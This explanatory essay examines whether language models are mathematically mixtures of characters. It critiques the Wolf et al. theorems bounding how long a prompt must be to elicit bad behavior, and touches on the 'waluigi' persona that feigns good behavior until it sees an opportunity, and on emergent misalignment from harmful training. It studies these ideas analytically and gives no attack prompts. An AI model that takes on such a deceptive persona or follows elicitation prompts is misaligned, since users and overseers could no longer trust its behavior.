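# Do trained language models decompose into separable latent characters?

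## What does it mean to call a language model a mixture of characters?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to texts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers that developers fit to a vast collection of human writing. The same network can write as a patient tutor, a film villain or a bored clerk. A popular explanation is that the model is a mixture of characters. This is easy to accept in a loose sense, but some proofs about the limits of AI safety rely on a strict mathematical sense.

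### Texts, prompts and training

The network works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the network again. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. A network that predicts one token at a time therefore determines a distribution over whole texts, and the mixture idea is about that distribution.

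A prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies before the model starts writing. It conditions the model's probability distribution over texts, which means keeping only the texts that begin with the prompt and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Prompting does not change the network's adjustable numbers.

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns only to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant. In 2021, researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful reply the likely continuation. In post-training, developers change the network itself by training it on dialogues and adjusting its parameters until its replies are closer to what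 they want. The resulting default character is the Assistant, which Marks and colleagues regard as a refined version of characters the model learned in pre-training.

### Two writers

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use the word "persona" often and vaguely. They define it as the set of traits, values and style that persists across one speaker's documents. Behavior can vary within a persona, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona if their values stay the same. A character in this sense is useful for prediction because the rest of a text is easier to guess once the opening shows who is speaking.

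A mixture is a probability distribution that is a weighted sum of other distributions, called its components. Here, the components are distributions over whole texts. Each component's weight is its share of the total before any prompt, and the weights add up to one.

Suppose two people write all the texts in a small corpus. The rude writer produces a tenth of the texts and is rude in 80% of sentences. The polite writer produces the rest and is rude in 2%. Neither writer's sentences depend on the ones before. A model that matched this corpus perfectly would be a mixture of the two writers with weights 0.1 and 0.9, and its first sentence would be rude with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098.

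If the prompt contains one rude sentence, the rude writer's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.08/0.098, about 0.82, because the rude writer accounts for 0.08 of the 0.098 probability of a rude sentence. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The probability that the next sentence is rude is then 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.02, about 0.66.

| Text so far | Weight of the rude writer | Chance that the next sentence is rude |
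|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 9.8% |
| One polite sentence | 0.02 | 3.7% |
| One rude sentence | 0.82 | 66% |
| Two rude sentences | 0.99 | 80% |

The jump from 9.8% to 66% comes from mixing whole texts rather than single sentences. A single writer who was rude at random in 9.8% of sentences would match the mixture on any one sentence. But just under 1% of that writer's texts would open with two rude sentences, compared with 6.4% of the mixture's, and a reader could not use one insult to predict the next.

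How fast the weights move depends on how much the writers differ, which is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a second distribution Q is the average, over text drawn from P, of the logarithm of the text's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence from the rude writer to the polite one is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.02) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.98), or about 2.63 nats per sentence. In the other direction it is 1.48, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. The two values differ because a rude sentence multiplies the odds on the rude writer by 40, while a polite one divides them by about five.

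Nothing in this arithmetic requires a component to be a person. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer the sources of the training text as an example of components. They sort the components into an ill-behaved and a well-behaved group and add up each group, which leaves

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where α is the weight of the ill-behaved component P₋. That component might pool internet trolls, swindlers and the speeches of villains in novels, who have little in common beyond behaving badly.

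A single component can also cover several characters, because it covers a whole text. Marks and colleagues show a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the job himself. A good continuation has to fit Linda's aims, David's aims and the outlook of the implied author. A mixture over whole texts could give a weight to stories of this kind, but it has no separate weight for David.

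### How the idea took shape

In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, a writer under the name janus published an essay called "Simulators". As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, theorists in the 2010s had debated designs such as agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. In the essay, janus argued that language models are instead simulators, which can generate a character with goals without having any goals themselves.

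Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested a version of the idea on a corpus built as a mixture. The corpus was an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions from a single author and no label for that author, and trained a small network on them. The network's own articles contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's did, but 31% of them individually fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only an O-type author.

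Andreas also examined the network's activations, the long list of numbers it computes on the way to each prediction. A simple linear classifier that took the activations at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations of A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Research on larger models still relies on reading and changing activations. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some trait or concept varies. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the output. For a persona, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses the mean activations over three contexts, each made up of 128 first-person statements.

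The simplest direction is a single unit of the network. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found one unit whose value predicted, with 92% accuracy, whether a review was favorable. Holding the unit at its highest or lowest value set the tone of the network's text, but tone is only one trait and much less than a character. Andreas also acknowledges that real models do not infer their authors as cleanly as the toy network did. In one sample from GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but also that her mother always made it for her as a child.

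Nardo (2023) added weights to this account in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, proposing that a language model starts with a prior, a set of initial weights, over every process that could have generated a text. In this view, the model's output is a "superposition" of these processes, and a prompt shifts the weights in a roughly Bayesian way. Nardo borrowed the names of two Nintendo characters, using "luigi" for the well-behaved character the developer wants and "waluigi" for its opposite, which may pretend to be the luigi for a while. Nardo conjectured that long conversations end with the model acting as the waluigi, because a single bad act rules out the luigi, whereas good behavior is consistent with either.

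This does not follow in an exact mixture. A polite sentence cuts the rude writer's weight from 0.10 to 0.02 without ruling that writer out, and polite sentences are far more common than rude ones. Averaged over the sentences the model might produce next, the rude writer's weight stays at exactly 0.10. If models slide toward bad characters more often than an exact mixture would, something other than the mixture is causing it.

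Nardo's mathematics is also inconsistent about how the characters combine. The post describes the model as interpolating between the characters' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, but a mixture averages the probabilities. These two methods define different models. For the two writers, averaging the log-odds with weights 0.1 and 0.9 makes a rude first sentence 3.3% likely, instead of the mixture's 9.8%. The inconsistency is probably just loose wording, since Nardo calls this statement of the theory quasi-formal.

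Shanahan and colleagues gave the idea a more cautious form. On their account, a chatbot generates a distribution of characters and narrows it as the dialogue goes on, rather than committing to one role in advance. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot thinks of an object and the player questions it, gives up, and asks for the answer. If the chatbot generates that answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing behavior, and they expressly decline to say whether the characters have any explicit representation inside the network.

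### Three claims and three tests

Three claims have been confused in this history. The first is that a model can portray many characters, which is obvious to anyone who has prompted one. The second, stronger claim is that the model infers which character is speaking. For this to be true, the opening of a text must produce a state in the network that varies with the author and affects the continuation. The encyclopedia experiment supports this on a tiny scale. The mixture claim is stronger still. It holds that the model's distribution is a weighted sum of the characters' distributions, with weights that exist before the prompt and then change by Bayes' rule.

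A model could portray characters and infer which one is writing without being a mixture of them. For example, a network might imitate both writers well but shift too little toward the rude one after a rude sentence, raising that writer's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 when Bayes' rule gives 0.82. The next sentence would then be rude about 25% of the time, not 66%. Users would still recognize two characters, and a classifier might well find the rude one in the activations. But anyone who used the mixture formula to calculate how many rude sentences make the rude writer dominant would get the wrong answer.

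Wolf and colleagues do a similar calculation in their theorem on eliciting bad behavior. To motivate the weighted sum, they cite Andreas for evidence that models infer behaviors from prompts, and Nardo for the superposition of personas. But Andreas's evidence is about inference, not the sum, and Nardo mostly proposes the sum without testing it.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, supply an actual argument, for base models. Human dialogue comes from speakers in particular states, with their own emotions, beliefs and goals. Write z for such a state, c for the conversation so far and u for the next utterance. Then the human distribution is

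p\*(u | c) = ∫ p\*(u | c, z) p\*(z | c) dz,

which amounts to picking a plausible speaker given the conversation and then letting that speaker talk. Pre-training minimizes the KL divergence from the training text to the model. With representative data and complete training, the model's distribution approaches the human one, and the human one is a mixture.

The argument is sound, but it establishes the sum only in an ideal limit. It also yields components finer than characters, since the same person angry and calm would count as two values of z. Finally, it covers only base models. Kang and colleagues hold that post-training changes a model so that the resulting assistant can no longer be described simply as a mixture over human speakers. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, apply their framework mainly to post-trained models.

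Whether a trained model is a mixture of characters in the strict sense therefore depends on whether its components are separable, stable and measurable. The example assumes that the writers are distinct people, but an observer of a real model has only the mixture as a whole. The observer must ask whether it splits into characters in one way or in many, and whether any such split appears in the model's writing or in its activations. The components must also be stable, because identifying a rude writer would be little help in predicting the next conversation if that writer became someone else whenever the subject turned to cooking. Finally, the example gives the weight of 0.1 and the divergence of 2.63 nats, but for a real pretrained model, as *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* points out, the prior over personas is unknown.

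## What do the elicitation bounds assume?

In their Behavior Expectation Bounds framework, Wolf and colleagues prove that the right prompt, if it is long enough, will bring out bad behavior in a language model that meets certain conditions. Each of their theorems is an elicitation bound, which gives a prompt length that is enough to do this. The results depend mainly on the conditions, and given them, the main proof takes only a few lines of Bayes' rule.

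### Scores, components and two definitions

The framework uses a function B to score every sentence for one behavior, such as politeness or helpfulness, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). B(P) is the average score of a sentence drawn from a distribution P, and B(P | s) is the average score of the next sentence after a prompt s.

Suppose a rude sentence scores −1 and a polite one +1. The rude writer from the earlier example then averages −0.6 and the polite writer +0.96, so their mixture averages 0.1 × (−0.6) + 0.9 × 0.96, or about 0.80. An unprompted mixture always scores the weighted average of its components. However a distribution is split in two, one part will therefore score at least as well as the whole and the other no better, but the theorem assumes much more than this.

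It needs the split into an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊ to hold for any number of sentences s₁…sₙ:

P(s₁…sₙ) = αP₋(s₁…sₙ) + (1 − α)P₊(s₁…sₙ).

After a prompt s, the odds on the ill-behaved component are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s),

so a prompt that is far more probable under P₋ than under P₊ can make up for a tiny α.

Definition 2 in the paper sets how different the components must be. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if, for every number of sentences n,

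E[ KL( P₋(· | s) ‖ P₊(· | s) ) ] > β, where s = s₁…sₙ is a random text from P₋.

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence, averaged over the n-sentence texts that the ill-behaved component P₋ might have written. It must exceed β for every n. For the two writers it is always 2.63 nats, because their sentences do not depend on what came before.

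Definition 5 adds the requirement of bad behavior. It calls a behavior α, β, γ-negatively-distinguishable in P if P splits as above with α greater than zero, P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊, and

B(P₋ | s) ≤ γ < 0 for every prompt s.

The next sentence from the ill-behaved component, P₋, must score γ or lower on average, whatever text comes before it.

### Theorem 1

If a model satisfies definition 5, then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the whole model scores below γ + ε. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

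(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

If α = e⁻²⁰ (about one in 485 million), β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 ≈ 4.7, so five sentences are enough. Making the component rarer is a weak defense because α appears only inside a logarithm. Training that made it another 148 times rarer would add only one sentence to the bound.

The proof starts by writing the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) for a whole text as the sum of the contributions of its sentences. By definition 2, each sentence contributes more than β on average when the text is sampled from P₋, so the average total over n sentences exceeds nβ. At least one text must reach that average, and that text serves as the prompt, though the proof doesn't identify it.

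If n is large enough, the prompt shifts almost all the weight to P₋, so the model's prediction for the next sentence is almost exactly P₋'s. Scores lie between −1 and +1, so if P₊ still has weight w, the model's score differs from P₋'s by at most 2w. Wolf and colleagues choose the prompt length that brings this difference below ε. Since P₋ scores γ or lower after every prompt, the model scores below γ + ε.

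In the example, the first 20 nats of evidence give the two components equal weight. The remaining 3.7 nats, from the log 1/ε and log 4 terms, bring the model close to P₋.

For the two writers, the theorem's bound holds but slightly overestimates how many sentences are needed. With α = 0.1, β = 2.63 and ε = 0.1, it gives 2.3 sentences, which rounds up to three. Two rude sentences already bring the mixture's score down to −0.59, close to the rude writer's −0.6.

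### Why the split must cover whole texts

By contrast, no prompt affects the next sentence of the writer who is rude at random in 9.8% of sentences, so no prompt can make rudeness likely. The paper's abstract extends the result to any behavior the model has a finite probability of showing, but with the proviso "within the limits of this framework". Without the proviso, the random writer would be a counterexample. Wolf and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

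The theorem does not apply to this writer because no fixed share of the texts stays rude as they get longer. About 0.1% of them open with three rude sentences, and fewer than one in ten billion open with ten. An always-rude component could not have a weight above this share at any length, and the share shrinks toward zero, so the weight would have to be zero. A component that was rude more often than not would run into the same problem, but at greater lengths.

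So besides occurring at a nonzero rate, the bad sentences have to cluster in certain texts, and the clustering has to continue for as long as the text does.

### A distance that must not fade

Definition 2 requires the same minimum distance after one sentence as after a hundred. Suppose instead that the first sentence adds 5 nats on average, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and so on. The total approaches but never reaches 10 nats. The table compares this with a constant 5 nats per sentence. Both cases start from α = e⁻²⁰ and assume that the text carries the average amount of evidence.

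| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of P₋ if each adds 5 nats | Weight of P₋ if the distance halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 485 million |
| 1 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 268,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 149 | 1 in 77,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 in 30,000 |

In the right-hand column, the weight can never rise above about 1 in 22,000, however long the prompt. The proof therefore no longer guarantees elicitation, though it is still possible because an exceptional text might carry far more evidence than the average one. The same fading distances would be enough for a heavier component with α = e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, because the argument then requires 8.7 nats and the first three sentences add 8.75.

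In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax the condition to

KL( P₋(· | s) ‖ P₊(· | s) ) > β/|s|^η for every s, with 0 ≤ η < 1,

where |s| is the number of sentences in s. The distance may now shrink toward zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough for the total to keep growing. The total grows roughly as βn^(1−η), which has no upper limit. If the kth sentence adds 5/√k nats, for instance, the example takes ten sentences instead of five. The cutoff at η = 1 is slightly cautious, since 5/k nats per sentence also add up without limit and would get there in 64 sentences. The relaxed condition is stricter in one respect, however. It applies to every possible prompt, whereas definition 2 only requires an average over texts that P₋ might write.

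The distance could shrink because P₊ may pool many sources, so its predictions can adapt to the preceding text. Suppose one in a hundred of its texts comes from a novelist who, when voicing a villain, writes exactly like the rude writer. Then P₊ gives any text at least a hundredth of the probability that the rude writer gives it, and the evidence for the rude writer over P₊ cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats. After a page of insults, a reader knows that the author is either the rude writer or the novelist but cannot learn which.

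Definition 2 fails in this case for every positive β. The model still turns rude after a page of insults, because both candidates would continue in the same way. If we move the novelist's villains into the ill-behaved group, the premise holds again. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for elicitation, and whether a model meets them can depend on how someone groups its components.

### Bad behavior after every prompt

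The ceiling γ in definition 5 is the theorem's strongest assumption, and an example shows why the proof needs it. Suppose a fifth of a model's texts open with an insult and continue in polite French, and the rest are in polite English throughout. The two components are easy to tell apart, and a few sentences of French in the prompt shift all the weight to the first. But that component produces insults only at the start of a text, so the model continues in polite French. No prompt can raise the probability of an insult above the 0.2 it has with no prompt.

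The rude writer passes the test because that writer's average score is −0.6 after any text. Ordinary characters are less consistent. For example, a man who insults strangers in political arguments may write civil recipes. If the prompt is the first half of one of his recipes, his next sentence will probably score well, so he no longer counts as ill-behaved under definition 5.

The same goes for Nardo's "waluigi" while it pretends to be a good character, because its next sentence then scores well on average. Theorem 1 as stated therefore does not cover a character that behaves well until it sees an opportunity. A pool of trolls, swindlers and villains has a similar weakness, since swindlers are charming for long stretches and a charming prompt would shift the pool toward them.

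The proof uses the ceiling only once, for the prompt already found. A weaker theorem could need only a single text that is both strong evidence for P₋ and likely to be followed by bad behavior from P₋. Such a text probably exists for many characters. Showing this would require knowing specifically how the character behaves in different settings, and definition 5 instead makes a blanket assumption of stability.

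### Stronger theorems, extra conditions

Theorem 1 shows that at least one suitable prompt exists. To show that most texts of a given length from P₋ would work, Wolf and colleagues also assume that the variance of the log-ratio across texts of n sentences stays below nσ² for some number σ. The required length is the larger of 4σ²/(β²δ) and (2/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. If σ equals β and δ is 0.1, the earlier example needs 40 sentences instead of five.

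Another theorem covers developers who sample n replies and show only the best-scoring one. A bad reply gets through only if all n come from P₋, so the prompt has to make P₋ more dominant. This adds log n to the sum in brackets. For n = 100, that is 4.6 nats, which lengthens the prompt by less than one sentence at β = 5.

When the developer places well-behaved text before the user's prompt, each sentence of that text is evidence for P₊, and the user needs a longer prompt to cancel it out. The extra length grows roughly in proportion to the length of the developer's text. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies have the same effect, so the user has to write more in total than with a single prompt.

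These last two theorems need stronger premises. The components must stay distinguishable after any opening that ends in a badly behaved sentence, and there must be an upper limit on how much evidence each well-behaved sentence supplies for P₊. Wolf and colleagues also assume that P₋ gives every badly behaved sentence a higher probability than P₊ does, whatever the preceding text. This is demanding if P₋ models the writing of internet trolls, because it would have to give a higher probability than P₊ even to a subtly misleading sentence in the middle of a tax guide.

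### The case for the premise

Wolf and colleagues justify the premise by arguing that a language model assigns probabilities according to the statistics of its training text. They conclude that one can always write the model as a weighted sum by treating the source of each text as a hidden variable.

Like the argument from Kang and colleagues, the argument from sources supports a sum only for a base model that has learned its corpus well. It does not show that the sum has the properties in definition 5. A website full of abuse is a source, but it may also contain apologies, jokes and technical help, and a prompt can match any of them. The argument also does not show that the site's text stays a fixed distance from everything else on the internet as the prompt grows.

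Wolf and colleagues offer two other kinds of support. They measure α and β using specially trained models as stand-ins for the components, and in an appendix they argue from the way activations cluster. They need the stand-ins because, as they acknowledge, there is no natural way to extract the true components from a model.

The paper acknowledges other limits too. The theorems concern only the next sentence, so a model that produces one bad sentence and then corrects itself counts as misaligned. Scoring paragraphs instead of sentences would address this, but it would also change α and β. The framework also assumes that each sentence has a true score, but real behaviors are hard to define and a sentence's meaning often depends on its context. The prompt lengths are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may work.

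Wolf and colleagues call their decomposition "one analyzable choice" for modeling the agents or personas in a language model. They leave it to future work to investigate whether actual models decompose this way and to find more realistic assumptions about how personas combine.

Some later research keeps the characters but doesn't need the sum. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant as its framework. It defines a "persona model" as the internal machinery that lets a network simulate characters, tell them apart and keep them coherent. This capacity has no α or β, so it can't be used to derive a prompt length.

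*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* also gives reason to doubt that a bound for one version of a model holds for the next. It compares models before and after further training on harmful data, using questionnaires that each model answers while playing various personas. The answers suggest that the personas became coarser and more binary. If so, the training changed the characters themselves rather than only shifting weight among them, and values of β and γ from the original model would not apply to the retrained one.

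## Does every model have such a decomposition, and is it unique?

In a weak sense, Wolf and colleagues are right that one can always write a language model as a mixture. Take any set A of texts, such as all texts that contain the word "butter". If the model gives some probability to texts inside A and some to texts outside it, then

P = P(A) · P(· | A) + (1 − P(A)) · P(· | not A).

Here P(A) is the total probability of the texts in A, and P(· | A) is the distribution left after discarding all other texts. The formula only divides texts into two groups. It would hold equally well for randomly typed letters, so the existence of a decomposition is not evidence that a model has characters.

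Two components can also share a text, so sorting texts into piles is only one way to split a model. In general, a split gives a fraction f(x) of each text x's probability to the first component and the rest to the second, where f(x) is between 0 and 1. Every two-component mixture arises in this way. The first component's weight α is the average of f, and f(x) is that component's weight after someone has read all of x. A model therefore has as many two-way splits as there are ways to assign fractions to texts. One reader, commenting on the blog post *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, refers to the "Preferred Decomposition Problem" and asks whether there is a preferred way to split a model's premise into simulated characters.

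### Why the rate of bad outputs is not evidence

The memoryless writer, who is rude at random in 9.8% of sentences, matches the two-writer mixture on any single sentence. A tester who counted the rude replies among a million one-sentence replies would therefore learn the rate very precisely but could not tell which source produced them. The evidence for a mixture comes from correlations between sentences of the same text.

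Even the memoryless writer formally has a very rude component. Let A be the set of texts whose first ten sentences are all rude, about one text in 12 billion. Each rude sentence in a prompt multiplies this component's weight by about ten, much as in the elicitation theorem. But after nine rude sentences its weight is only 9.8%, which is the chance that the tenth sentence is rude. Although the mixture formula is correct at every step, it adds nothing to what we already knew.

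Correlation alone doesn't establish a mixture either. A single moody writer could be rude 66% of the time after a rude sentence and 3.7% of the time after a polite one. If this writer's first sentence is rude 9.8% of the time, the writer matches the two-writer mixture on every pair of neighboring sentences. The two differ only in sequences of three or more sentences.

| Text so far | Two writers | Memoryless writer | Moody writer |
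|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| One rude sentence | 66% | 9.8% | 66% |
| Two rude sentences | 80% | 9.8% | 66% |
| Rude, then polite | 39% | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| Polite, then rude | 39% | 9.8% | 66% |
| Share of rude sentences in a very long text | 80% or 2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

An insult from the two writers is equally strong evidence wherever it occurs, because the author never changes, whereas only the latest sentence matters for the moody writer. Every long text by the moody writer contains rude and polite passages in the same proportions, so there is no fixed share of rude texts to use as α, even though a reader might well describe the passages as two characters.

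### When the components are unique

Statisticians call a mixture identifiable if the overall distribution determines its components and weights, apart from their order. Whether a mixture is identifiable depends on which components are allowed. Teicher (1963, *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*) proved that a finite mixture of normal distributions, or bell curves, is identifiable. If infinitely many components are allowed, the decomposition is no longer unique, because a wide bell curve is also a mixture of narrower ones.

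Yakowitz and Spragins showed in 1968 that finite mixtures from a family of distributions are identifiable exactly when the family is linearly independent, meaning that no member is a weighted sum of others, even with negative weights. As Yakowitz recounts in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*, the Poisson family meets this condition, but the uniform and binomial families do not. The uniform family fails because, for example, the uniform distribution from 0 to 2 is an equal mixture of the uniform distributions from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

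The family of all distributions over texts fails this test. The "butter" formula writes one member of the family as a weighted sum of two others, and we can split those again. More data would not help, because identifiability concerns what one could recover from exact knowledge of the distribution, as Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. A language model comes close to providing that knowledge, since a program can compute the probability of any text, but there are still just as many ways to split the distribution.

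A decomposition can be unique only if we restrict the components. The most useful restriction is conditional independence, which means that once we know which component produced a text, knowing some of its sentences does not help us predict the others. The two writers satisfy this condition by construction.

Two sentences per text are still too few. Suppose the rude writer had a weight of 13.1% instead of 10% and was rude in 70% of sentences instead of 80%, while the polite writer was rude in 0.7% instead of 2%. Every pair of sentences would be as probable as before, up to rounding. Three sentences are enough to distinguish the two mixtures, since 5.1% of texts from the original mixture open with three rude sentences, compared with 4.5% from the alternative.

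Allman and colleagues derive the general version from a theorem by Kruskal. With three conditionally independent observations and r classes, the classes and their weights are unique if

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

where Iⱼ is the largest number such that any Iⱼ of the classes have linearly independent distributions for observation j. For two writers with different rates of rudeness, each Iⱼ is 2, and the condition just holds because 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

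More classes generally require more observations. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) covers groups in which all observations come from one component and follow the same distribution. With 2m − 1 observations per group, any mixture of m components is unique among mixtures of at most m components. For a thousand writers, that would be 1,999 sentences per text. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, reduce the number to (2m − 1)/(k − 1) when every k of the components are linearly independent.

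The number of sentences needed depends heavily on how much the tester records. If the tester only marks each sentence as rude or polite, any three writers are linearly dependent, so k is 2 and the number stays at 1,999. If the tester records each sentence in full and all thousand writers are linearly independent, three sentences are enough. According to *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020), two are enough under a stronger condition called joint irreducibility, which holds, for instance, if every writer has some sentence that no other writer uses.

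These results are strong, but they assume a lot. Allman and colleagues take the number of classes as known and don't address how to find it. More importantly, sentences by a real author are not independent. They share a topic, a plot and a set of names, and one sentence may be a reply to another. If components can contain arbitrary dependence of this kind, the "butter" split is allowed again.

Allman and colleagues also treat hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from one observation to the next. They show that, for almost all parameter values, 2r − 1 consecutive observations are enough to recover r hidden states. Such a model can describe a writer whose mood changes within a text, but those moods are not components of a mixture over whole texts. An analyst could therefore use the theorem to recover "angry" and "calm" from a model's output and still have no mixture weights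 to put into an elicitation bound.

### Two cases with a canonical answer

De Finetti's theorem requires a symmetry in the data instead of a list of permitted components. The sequence must be exchangeable, which means that reordering it never changes its probability. The table has an example of this symmetry, with 39% for both mixed orders. By the theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence of rude and polite sentences is a mixture of memoryless writers, each with a fixed rate of rudeness, and the weights on those rates are unique. We could in principle observe the hidden variable, the writer's rate of rudeness, because it is the share of rude sentences in an endless text.

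The sequence has to be infinite. Suppose a text has two sentences, exactly one is rude, and either order is equally likely. This distribution is exchangeable, but no mixture of memoryless writers produces it, because a memoryless writer who is sometimes rude will sometimes be rude in both sentences.

Real text isn't exchangeable, since shuffling the sentences of a story ruins it. The ergodic decomposition is a weaker but much broader result that applies even when order matters. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, calls a process stationary if each string has the same probability at every position in the text. A process is ergodic if each string's long-run frequency is the same in every text. By this theorem, every stationary distribution is a mixture of stationary ergodic ones, with unique weights.

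This gives sensible results for the three sources in the table. The two writers are two ergodic components with weights 0.1 and 0.9, while the memoryless writer and the moody writer are one component each. We can still split the memoryless writer's texts by their first sentence, but the pieces are not stationary. If the first sentence in a piece is always rude, the share of rude sentences still returns to 9.8% from the second sentence on.

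Dębowski also gives an equivalent test. A stationary process has more than one ergodic component exactly when some yes-or-no fact about each text is uncertain beforehand, but a reader could work it out with near certainty from any long enough passage. A person's character might be such a fact, but so might the topic. Dębowski's example is a random book from a library, where a reader can tell whether the subject is mathematics or paleontology by counting words such as "bijection" or "fossil". An ergodic decomposition of a library would separate books by subject as well as by character, and an author who wrote at length on both subjects would appear in two components.

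There may also be too many components to list. Another of Dębowski's examples is equivalent to picking a rate of rudeness uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeping it for the entire text. After k rude sentences out of n, the probability that the next is rude is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The decomposition is unique, but each component has weight zero. Only a range of components, such as all writers who are rude more than half the time, has a positive α, and we have to choose where that range begins.

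### Training text as a mixture of sources

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, apply this theory to language models. They treat internet text as a nonergodic source, a weighted sum of ergodic components, and argue that a network trained to predict such text has to narrow down which component it comes from as it processes more of the text. They describe a hierarchy of things for the network to infer, from language and genre to author and attitude.

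In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on filler words interspersed with a name. Half the sequences used only "Mr. Wonka" and half only "Mr. Dursley". The trained network predicted the first name in a sequence with low confidence and every later one with high confidence. In another experiment, each sequence consisted of flips of one coin from a bag of coins with different biases. On flips of a fair coin, the network's predictions got worse at first and then improved. The formula for the exact mixture gives the same result. For example, with three coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, one head raises the predicted chance of another to 58%, although the correct figure for the fair coin is 50%.

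The transformers' average error closely followed the theoretical curve at each position in the text. This is good evidence that networks can learn a mixture when trained on one. Riechers and colleagues built the components themselves, so the result isn't evidence about which mixture a large model has learned. For internet text, they assume nonergodicity and don't identify the components.

We can't settle the question from the shape of a real model's learning curve either. For large bags of coins, the uncertainty still to be resolved after ℓ flips falls as about 1/(2ℓ), which is a power law. Researchers have also seen power laws in the errors of models trained on natural language, but Riechers and colleagues point out that nested grammar can produce a power law even in a source with only one component.

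### Where text and real models break the conditions

Neither theorem covers documents that begin and end. A letter opens with a greeting and closes with a signature, so position matters. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes that human language is generally considered stationary, but that a language model's end-of-text marker makes the process nonergodic if nothing can follow the marker. If every text eventually stops and we fill the positions after it with end markers, all texts have the same long-run frequencies, so this kind of nonergodicity has nothing to do with authors.

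We could instead join documents end to end and let a new author start after each marker. That stream would be ergodic, because any long stretch would contain both writers in the usual proportions. The two-writer mixture would become a single component, although every document would be the same as before.

The model's context window, the limited number of tokens it can read at once, poses a further problem. When a text outgrows the window, the oldest token drops out each time a new one arrives, as *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* describes. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a model is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. The states are all the token sequences that fit in the window. The paper proves that the chain has a single long-run distribution, which does not depend on the prompt. A model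 that wrote forever would therefore have exactly one ergodic component, and no character could last permanently.

This may have no practical consequences, because the chain can take extremely long to settle. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. At the usual temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, the model took about 300 steps to reach its long-run distribution. At a low temperature of 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps. For a model as large as GPT-3, they count about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions between states. Their bound on the rate of convergence depends on the probability of the least likely transition over a full window of steps, so at that scale the bound is uninformative for any amount of text that people could ever generate.

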